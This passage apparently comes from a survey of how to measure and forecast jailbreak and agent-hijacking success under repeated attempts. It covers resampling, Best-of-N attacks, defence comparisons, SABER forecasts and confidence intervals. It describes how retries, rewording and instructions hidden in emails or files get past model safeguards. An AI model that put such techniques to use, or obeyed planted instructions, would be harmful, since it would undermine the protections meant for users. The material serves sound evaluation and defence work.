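Plain resampling also works at an ordinary temperature. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and none succeeded with one reply each. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, their software's default. About 42% of the requests succeeded at least once by one author's informal reading, and between 50% and 100% did according to three automatic judges. A tester who reports an any-of-k rate for an attack should therefore also report the rate for the unaltered request under the same settings.

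The number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites the request in several rounds succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 replies per goal, and an attack that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% with one reply per goal. When both could use up to five replies, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, which may explain part of its fall.

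Two attacks can use different amounts of computation even when they make the same number of attempts. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculate that the single reply at the end of a standard GCG run takes less than 0.01% of the run's computation. The search for a better prompt takes almost all the rest. When they kept the total computation fixed but used part of it to sample more replies, the success rates of several attacks rose by up to 37 percentage points. The usual test, with a long search and one greedy reply, can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

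### What a 99.8% stopping rate can hide

Developers often describe a defence by the share of attempts it stops, but a defence that stops a larger share can still fail on more goals when an attacker retries. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences for the model Gemma 2 9B, using 100 goals and 100 attempts at each. SAGE instructs the target model to assess the request before answering it, within a single reply. LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens the request first. With SAGE, 99.8% of single attempts failed, compared with 95.6% with LlamaGuard. Over 100 attempts, however, at least one attempt succeeded on 12 of the goals with SAGE and on 10 with LlamaGuard.

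The spread of successes across goals explains the result. SAGE let through only 23 of 10,000 attempts, but these fell on 12 goals, about two on each. LlamaGuard let through 444, concentrated on 10 goals, about 44 on each. If every goal had the same p, the retry formula would predict about 21 lost goals for SAGE and 99 for LlamaGuard. SAGE therefore resembled the suite in which many goals fail rarely, while LlamaGuard resembled the one in which a few goals fail often.

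Over 100 attempts, the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better. When Zhang and colleagues reran an earlier version of the SAGE test on Gemma with another seed and different hardware, the count fell from 15 goals to 8. The stopping rates also include some requests that LlamaGuard passed but the target refused, so they don't measure the defences alone.

Retries also weaken SAGE because the target samples its safety verdict along with its answer. Suppose that a screening step wrongly passes 5% of harmful requests, and that the target always answers the requests that pass. If the step samples a new verdict at each attempt, every attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker succeeds on 64% of goals within 20 attempts. If the verdict for a given prompt is fixed, the attacker succeeds on 5% of goals at the first attempt and never succeeds on the rest by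 resending the same prompt. However, changing the wording can produce a new verdict even from a fixed screen.

To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues lowered the target's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes the random draw from everything the target writes. They tested it with no defence, with SAGE, and with SelfDefend, which gets its verdict from a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. The table shows how many of 100 goals had at least one success in 100 attempts, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

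| Target | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |

Without sampling, attacks succeeded on 44% to 100% fewer goals against SAGE, 17% to 38% fewer against SelfDefend, and 12% to 24% fewer against the undefended targets. The gap between SAGE and SelfDefend is too large to be chance on the three smaller targets, but it could be chance on the 70-billion-parameter model. The redrawn verdict may not explain the whole effect, since temperature may also change how often a target complies. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests such a self-check once per goal will overestimate its protection against someone who retries.

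### When retries are not new attempts

Zhang and colleagues also found that some of their earlier results did not measure retries. While preparing a larger run, they counted the different prompts one of their attacks had sent and found only one per goal, because the attack always turned a given goal into the same text. The target was also running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the attack's 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by how the server batched requests.

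The individual replies did not reveal the problem, because each was a genuine reply from the model. The success rate per attempt was still valid for greedy decoding, but the any-of-100 rate was not, because it measured how often server noise happened to change a result. An audit of 95 stored sets of results found the same fault in every set where the attack produced a fixed prompt. Zhang and colleagues then set the temperature to 1 for all attacks and reran the whole comparison.

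As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct replies to each goal, taking the median over all goals, and dividing it by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that nearly every reply was different, and their corrected main results score between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, because a filter that blocks a request may return the same fixed message every time, and a target that refuses consistently may use nearly the same words.

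Rounding differences alone can produce many distinct texts, even under greedy decoding, so a high value does not prove independence either. The tester should also confirm from the logs that sampling was on and that the seed changed. Software that stores and reuses replies can cause a similar fault. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) therefore verified that its repeated samples came from separate runs before estimating failure rates.

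Attempts can also affect one another. If a user asks again in the same conversation, the model reads its earlier refusal before it replies. Many automated attacks use each failed reply to improve the next prompt. In a test of an agent, a file or email left over from one run can change the next unless the harness resets the environment. For all these cases, a more general formula replaces the single p:

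P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and each later p is the chance that an attempt succeeds if all earlier ones failed. If the attacker learns from failure, these values may rise from one attempt to the next. If the retries are exact copies of a failed first attempt, the later values are zero and the any-of-k rate stays at p₁. A tester who starts a new conversation for every attempt measures plain resampling and may underestimate an attacker who adapts.

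### Retries against agents

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, published an early measurement of retries against agents in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. The attacks covered five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files.

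The average success rate across the five tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% after CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If the chance of success per attempt had been 57% in every case, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. The lower figure suggests that the cases differed widely, with the attack failing all 25 times in about a fifth of them. CAISI also found large differences between tasks, so the average is a poor measure of the risk of the most damaging one.

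Better attacks made a larger difference than retries in CAISI's tests. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks not used during development. The new attacks raised the success rate to 81%, from 11% for the strongest existing attack. The two experiments used different tasks, so the gains are not directly comparable, but testing repeats of one fixed attack clearly does not cover everything a determined attacker can do.

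A later public competition let people both retry and adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants tried to hijack agents based on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Dziemian (2026), writing for the organiser Gray Swan, counts over 272,000 attempts, or about 21,000 per model. If that many attempts were independent, even a p of 0.02% would give a 98% chance of at least one success. An any-of-k rate cannot rank the models here because it is 100% for all 13. The number of successful attacks could rank them, and CAISI reports that it differed sharply between models.

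### Which rate fits which attacker?

An attacker who can retry cheaply and can tell when a reply is useful needs only one success. The any-of-k rate fits this case, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can realistically make before running out of money or losing the account. The number of attempts needed for a first success is also worth reporting. In a study by Zhang and colleagues of three models with no defence, one attack typically needed fewer than two attempts for a goal it could break, while another needed between 11 and 25. Despite this difference, the two attacks had similar any-of-100 rates on Llama 3.1 8B, at 95% and 89%.

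An ordinary user who presses "regenerate" makes perhaps two or three attempts with the same wording. The any-of-2 or any-of-3 rate for unaltered requests, measured at the settings users get, describes that user's risk. A provider may want to know how many harmful replies all its users will receive. The average p is enough for this, even if p varies widely between requests, because the expected number of harmful replies is the number of requests multiplied by the average p. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a million requests a day with a p of one in a million produce one harmful reply a day on average. The average must reflect the requests users really send, and a list of harmful test prompts does not represent those requests.

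The one-attempt rate fits attackers who have only one chance, for example because the agent's owner would notice a failed attempt and block the sender. If these attackers can rehearse on their own copy of the system, the relevant figure is the one-attempt rate of the most reliable attack they find. The all-of-k rate fits an attacker who needs the same attack to work every time. Instructions hidden on a public web page get one chance with each agent that reads the page, so the average p predicts how many agents the attacker will hijack, and the any-of-k rate predicts whether any will be hijacked.

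The number of attempts measured can affect which defence looks better. On Gemma 2 9B, an attacker with one attempt succeeded about 19 times as often against LlamaGuard as against SAGE, but with 100 attempts per goal, the attacker achieved about the same number of goals against both. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts, so that readers can compare systems at different numbers of attempts and see where their curves cross.

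## Can the risk at thousands of attempts be predicted from a hundred?

A test with 1,000 attempts at each of 159 goals needs 159,000 replies and as many verdicts from the judge. Testers would rather make 100 attempts per goal and calculate the risk at 1,000 from the results. The combinatorial estimator applied earlier to the invented table can estimate the risk for any number of attempts up to 100 without assuming how p varies between goals.

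Suppose 2 of 100 attempts succeeded. The probability that a random set of ten attempts misses both successes is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 81%, so the any-of-10 rate is 19%. The any-of-50 rate is 75%, and the any-of-100 rate is 100% because the full set includes both successes. Zhang and colleagues use the same counts to calculate the average number of attempts needed to get the first success. For c successes in n attempts, it is (n + 1) / (c + 1), or about 34 here.

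The estimator cannot estimate risk for more attempts than were stored. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a tester who wants to go further has to extrapolate.

### Why the observed rates predict too little

The simplest extrapolation, the plug-in method, estimates each goal's p as its observed share of successes, c/n, and puts that into the retry formula. A goal with one success in 100 attempts gets a p of 1%, which makes at least one success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. A goal with no successes gets a p of zero, so its predicted chance of success stays at zero however large k becomes. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore practically the share of goals on which the attack had already succeeded at least once after 100.

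The error can be large. If every goal had a p of 0.5%, all 100 attempts would fail for about 61% of goals. The plug-in method would then forecast a success rate of 39% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate would be 99%.

### The power law in Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Another approach is to extend the curve itself. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that changes a request at random on each attempt, for example by altering its capitalization. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack broke 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

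−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. This curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a tester can extend it with a ruler. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the logarithm on the left fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halved it.

Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best. The test procedure also flattened some curves. The harness stopped attacking a request once the automatic judge flagged a success, but human reviewers later overturned some of those verdicts. Those requests then counted as unbroken, although they had not received their full number of attempts.

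The power law appears even though, for a single goal, the chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the spread of p across goals. After k attempts, most of the unbroken goals have a p below about 1/k, so how fast the share of unbroken goals shrinks depends on how many goals have a p very close to zero.

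They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If b is 0.5, for example, making 100 times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to a tenth of what it was. The result also explains why one Llama 3 model in Hughes and colleagues' data failed faster than a power law allows. The attack broke every request within the attempts available, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

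### How SABER makes a forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method called SABER on the same idea. The tester makes n attempts at each goal and counts the successes. SABER then assumes that the values of p across goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to:

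p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The number α controls how the goals are spread near zero, and β does the same near one. If α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, so many goals are very hard to break.

To find α and β, the software uses the beta-binomial formula, which gives the probability of c successes in n attempts at a goal drawn from this distribution:

P(c successes) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

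B is the beta function, a standard integral that makes the probabilities add up to one. The software picks the α and β that make the counts across all goals most probable. Having no success in 100 attempts at a goal is now evidence that its p is low, but the fit does not treat its p as zero. Kazdan and colleagues had published the same kind of fit in October 2025.

Averaging (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution gives the share of goals that remain unbroken. For large k it is approximately:

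unbroken share = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part in brackets does not depend on k, so it cancels out if the forecast starts from a measured point. This gives the "anchored" estimator, the version of SABER that usually performed best:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / k)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of goals after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.4, or 0.398. The unbroken share falls from 40% to 16%, so the forecast is that 84% of goals will be broken after 1,000 attempts. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is 94%.

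A tester can also solve the formula for the number of attempts that would break a chosen share of goals, but the answer is very sensitive to α:

| Fitted α | Forecast at 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to break 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 102,400 |
| 0.4 | 84% | about 18,100 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 6,400 |

A small α means slow growth, because many goals are close to unbreakable. (A remark in the SABER paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas agree with the table.)

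### How accurate were the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two target models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts at each goal to establish the true rate at 1,000, then gave the forecasting methods only 100 of those attempts. Besides random text changes, the attacks were ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is appended to a request, and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites requests. These are the results with HarmBench's own judge:

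| Attack | Target | Measured at 1,000 | Plug-in forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

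Across all 12 combinations, SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method. SABER's largest error was 6 points. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, which suggests that SABER is more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

The fitted distributions also explain why the ranking of two attacks reversed. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes, but by 15 attempts the random changes had broken more goals. The average of the fitted Beta distribution, α / (α + β), was about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes, but α was only 0.16 for ADV-LLM, against 0.37 for the random changes. This means ADV-LLM broke some goals easily but had almost no chance on many others, so retries helped it less.

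The Beta distribution fit adequately in nine of the 12 combinations, according to a statistical test. In the two clearest failures, the forecasts were still within 2.3 points of the measured rate. Cutting the list from 159 goals to 80 raised SABER's average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

The test favoured the method by using the same goals, attack, target and judge for the 100 attempts and the true rate, so only the number of attempts changed. It supports forecasts for ten times as many attempts as were observed, under stable conditions.

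### Does the power law hold further out?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an account published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, argue that a strong attack changes the form of the curve. Without an attack, or with a weak one, the unbroken share falls as a power of k. With a strong attack, it also shrinks by a constant factor at every attempt:

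unbroken share = C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data. The power law assumes that some goals have a p arbitrarily close to zero. The exponential term appears if the attack gives even the hardest goal some minimum chance of success. Under attack, the curve for a small Llama model bent away from the power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it.

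If the attack in the worked example had at least a 0.5% chance of success per attempt on every goal, the true rate at 1,000 attempts would be at least 99%, and the 84% forecast from 100 attempts would be far too low. But after 100 attempts, most goals with a 0.5% chance would still be unbroken and would look the same as far harder ones.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this explanation of the exponential term. Any real list of goals is finite, so it has a hardest goal. Once the attack has broken nearly everything else, the remaining curve is that goal's (1 − p)^k, which is exponential. A longer list would therefore delay the change to an exponential curve, even with the same attack and model. Consistent with this, curves for smaller random subsets of the 400 goals in Biroli's data became exponential earlier than curves for larger ones. Biroli did not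 rerun the Kempner experiments, so a strong attack may still have the effect that Halder and colleagues describe.

The exponent also changed before that point. For one small Qwen model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli explains this with a distribution that has fewer extremely hard goals than SABER's Beta distribution. In forecasts up to 10,000 attempts for two Qwen models, Biroli's distribution gave an unbroken share that was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. A steepening curve would also help explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

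The alternative does not yet reduce the amount of testing needed, however. Biroli describes the forecast as using 100 variations of each prompt, but the fit used 300 replies to each variation, or 30,000 replies per goal. Most of the experiments also added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outside attacker cannot do. The results are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about what a tester can learn from 100 ordinary attempts.

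### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A developer may face a different problem, in which users send huge numbers of different prompts and only a few are dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be. They measure p for each prompt in a small sample, keep the ten highest values and extend the trend among them. They assume that −log p for the most dangerous of n prompts falls as a power of n.

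In an invented example, −log p is 20 for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 14 for the most dangerous in 1,000. It falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it should be 9.8 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 6.9 for the worst in 100,000. Between 100 and 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt's p rises from two in a billion to about one in a thousand. A test with one reply per prompt would almost certainly have found nothing in the first 1,000 prompts.

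For misuse such as requests for dangerous chemical instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are much less precise than SABER's, which are off by a few percentage points, but they can distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a thousand.

Most of these tests used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one exact harmful reply. This method can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it ignores other wordings that would be just as harmful. In a smaller experiment that sampled real replies, forecasts of whether the highest p would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so another sample could give a noticeably different answer.

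### When some goals cannot be broken

All these forecasts depend on an assumption about goals that have not yet broken. Schaeffer and colleagues note that n attempts cannot resolve per-attempt success probabilities below 1/n. A goal with a 0.01% chance of breaking on each attempt has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and a goal that a filter always blocks is certain to survive them. The two goals will usually have identical records after 100 attempts, even though the first has a 63% chance of breaking within 10,000 attempts and the second has no chance of breaking.

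A Beta distribution gives no weight to a p of exactly zero, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. Feng and colleagues describe a correction for a share π of unbreakable goals:

ASR@k = (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α))

The success rate then cannot exceed 1 − π. Suppose that 25 of the worked example's 100 goals are unbreakable, which leaves 15 breakable goals among the 40 still unbroken at 100 attempts. If α is still 0.4 for those 15, about six of them will remain unbroken at 1,000 attempts. The forecast becomes 69% instead of 84%, and the rate can never exceed 75%. In practice, a fit that ignored the unbreakable goals would probably give a lower α, which would reduce the error at 1,000 attempts, but its forecast would still have no ceiling below 100%.

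A tester rarely knows π, and 100 attempts are not enough to estimate it well. The most useful check is to make more attempts at the unbroken goals. Kazdan and colleagues propose a similar rule for the whole test, in which each new attempt goes to the goal with the fewest successes so far. A goal with a p of 25% and one with a p of 75% will both break long before 1,000 attempts, so measuring either p precisely adds little. The rule assumes that every p is above zero. An unbreakable goal would keep receiving attempts, so testers who use the rule should set a limit per goal.

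Errors by the judge can also make an unbreakable goal appear breakable. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a goal with a true p of zero has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success within 1,000 attempts. In Biroli's test of one Qwen model with 10,000 attempts per goal, one automatic judge recorded at least 90 successes on each of the 400 goals. When a success required two judges to agree, 39 goals remained unbroken.

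### Changing targets and real attackers

The fitted α applies only to the combination of goals, attack, target and judge used in the test. If the provider updates the model or its filters partway through the 100 attempts, the fit mixes data from two targets and may describe neither. If the update comes after the test, the fit is still valid for the old system, but that system no longer exists.

The attempts must also be independent, and they may not be if several replies share one wording. Hughes and colleagues found that resending a prompt that had worked produced another harmful reply only about 20% of the time. That is still far above the average p for a hard goal, so some wordings work much better than others. Ten replies to each of ten wordings are therefore a less varied sample than one reply to each of 100. The harness should collect attempts the same way the forecast assumes the attacker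 will.

SABER, the fit by Kazdan and colleagues and the method of Jones and colleagues don't account for attackers who learn from failed attempts, so they can underestimate the risk from them. Even a fixed addition to an attack can shift the whole curve. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random text changes with a second known attack, the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A forecast based on the first attack alone would not have predicted this drop.

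Account bans and rate limits can lower the risk by stopping an attacker before the forecast number of attempts. If a provider suspends an account after 50 suspicious requests, an attacker needs at least 20 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. For an attacker with only one account, the tester can measure the any-of-50 rate directly instead of forecasting it. Cost may not be much of an obstacle, since 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost Hughes and colleagues about $9.

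## How noisy is a measured success rate, and how many runs does it need?

If a tester repeated a red-team test with new goals, the success rate would change somewhat even if the target stayed the same. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. For one attempt at each of n independent goals, it is:

standard error = √( ASR × (1 − ASR) / n )

Suppose an attack succeeds on 15 of 50 goals, or 30%. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, because 95% of a normal distribution lies that close to its mean. Here that is about 13 points, so the interval runs from 17% to 43%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew 50 new goals and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many goals.

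*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. Safety researchers rarely report this uncertainty, even though their test sets are small, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Most sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies used as few as 40. At a success rate of 50%, where the noise is greatest, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way with 500 prompts and 15 points with 40.

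### Why the usual interval fails near zero

If no attack succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 0%, as if it were certain that no attack could ever succeed. With one success in 50, the interval extends below zero, even though a success rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

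[ ASR + z²/2n ± z × √( ASR(1 − ASR)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number of successes or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting the observed number or more.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
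|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 15 of 50 | 17.3% to 42.7% | 19.1% to 43.8% | 17.9% to 44.6% |

The confidence interval for a rare event extends further above the measured rate than below it. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found three safety failures in 90 cases from Claude. That is a rate of 3.3%, with an exact interval from 0.7% to 9.4%. The interval becomes more symmetric with more data. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.85% with a Wilson interval from 3.30% to 4.49%, a width that implies about 4,000 prompts.

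*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked these methods on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the method does much worse when the true rate is near zero. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 100 goals has a 37% chance of recording no successes. The normal interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so the 95% interval contains the true rate at most 63% of the time.

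Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, calculated by assuming all true rates are equally likely and then updating on the results. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. A tester who wants to claim that a failure rate is low may still prefer Clopper-Pearson because, if the attempts are independent, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

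A simpler bound is enough when nothing succeeded. If the true rate is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 50 failed attempts with no successes, the bound is about 6%. This is lower than the 7.1% in the table because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 299 trials without a harmful result.

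For a fixed number of prompts, a test with zero failures is less informative about rarer harms. Kaur gives the example of a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. Zero failures are about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so finding none is good evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same result barely helps to distinguish those two rates.

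### Two sources of noise

A tester who makes several attempts at each goal cannot simply put the total number of attempts into these formulas. The result depends on which goals the tester happened to choose and on how the random attempts at those goals turned out. For m goals drawn at random from a larger population, with r independent attempts at each:

Var(measured rate) = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mr)

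The standard error is the square root of this variance. Var(p) measures how much the per-attempt success probability differs between goals, and E[p(1 − p)] is the variance of a single attempt at a given goal, averaged over goals. Adding goals reduces the contribution of both terms, while repeating attempts at the same goals reduces only that of the second.

Var(p) equals E[p²] − (E[p])², and E[p(1 − p)] equals E[p] − E[p²], so the two add up to E[p] × (1 − E[p]). With one attempt per goal, the formula therefore gives the ordinary standard error. Whether repeats are useful depends on how this total is divided between the two terms. If every goal has a p of 5%, all the noise comes from the attempts, and repeating a goal reduces it as much as adding a new one. Repeats don't help if attempts always succeed on 5% of goals and never on the others, because all the noise then comes from the choice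 of goals.

The invented results near the start, with ten goals and five attempts at each, lie between these extremes. The attack's success share was 0% on three goals, 20% on three, 40% on two, 80% on one and 100% on one. The standard deviation of these ten shares is 34 points. Dividing it by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 10.8 points for the 32% average. A tester who treated the 50 attempts as independent would calculate a standard error of 6.6 points and report an interval of plus or minus 13 points instead of 21. Even 21 is slightly too small, because with only ten goals the multiplier should be 2.26 rather than 1.96, which gives 24.

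Miller warns against pooling answers for this reason. The remedy is to average the attempts at each goal, then calculate the standard error across goals. For an any-of-k rate, each goal gives a single yes or no, so n in the Wilson formula is the number of goals, however large k is. In the invented example, attacks succeeded at least once on seven of the ten goals, a rate of 70% with a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%.

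The 10.8-point standard error applies to an estimate about harmful requests in general. What NIST calls benchmark accuracy covers only the ten goals in the test, so the selection of goals adds no noise. The Var(p)/m term drops out, which cuts the standard error by about half, to 5.3 points.

Real goals also differ widely in how likely they are to produce a failure. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times. Three of the models had average failure rates of roughly 7% to 11%, and the fourth had 32%. If each model had been equally likely to fail on every prompt, only about 65% of the pairs would have had no failures.

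### More goals or more repeats?

The invented results allow a rough estimate of both sources of noise, about 0.089 for Var(p) and 0.140 for E[p(1 − p)]. Putting these into the formula gives the standard error for other designs:

| Goals | Attempts per goal | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 10.8 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.8 points |
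| 10 | 50 | 500 | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 points |

Fifty goals with one attempt each give a more precise average than ten goals with 50 attempts each, with a tenth of the queries. For a fixed number of attempts, spreading them over more goals never makes the average less precise, because the attempt noise depends only on the total number of attempts, mr, while the noise from differences between goals, Var(p)/m, falls as m grows.

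Goals can cost more than attempts, however. Someone has to write and check each one, and some attacks run a long search for every new goal. If a new goal costs C times as much as an attempt, the most precise design for a given budget uses this many attempts per goal:

r = √( C × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) )

With the invented values, five attempts per goal is best if a new goal takes 16 times the resources of an attempt. Attacks such as GCG use nearly all their computation to find a prompt, so it makes sense to collect many replies to each prompt.

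Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise. It makes each goal's p nearly zero or one, so E[p(1 − p)] disappears but Var(p) grows. In Miller's example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1, so Var(p) is 1/12. At temperature 0, half the questions always succeed and half always fail, so Var(p) rises to 1/4. A single reply per question is then exactly as noisy at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. Repeating each question at temperature 1 could cut the variance by up to two-thirds, but repeats at temperature 0 would not reduce it.

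A tester needs at least two attempts per goal to separate the two sources of noise, and many more to measure an any-of-k rate or find goals where attacks only occasionally succeed. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt for labelling individual prompts as safe or unsafe, and more at high temperature. A tester who wants to measure the average precisely and also find weak spots could attempt every available goal once and a random subset many times.

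### When the goals are related

Even different goals may not be independent. A test list might contain ten versions of one request with only the product or the city changed. A target that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated goals. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

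design effect = 1 + (v − 1) × ρ

Here v is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. The formula also covers repeated attempts at one goal, which form a group. In the invented results ρ is about 0.39, so five attempts per goal give a design effect of 2.6, and the 50 attempts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones.

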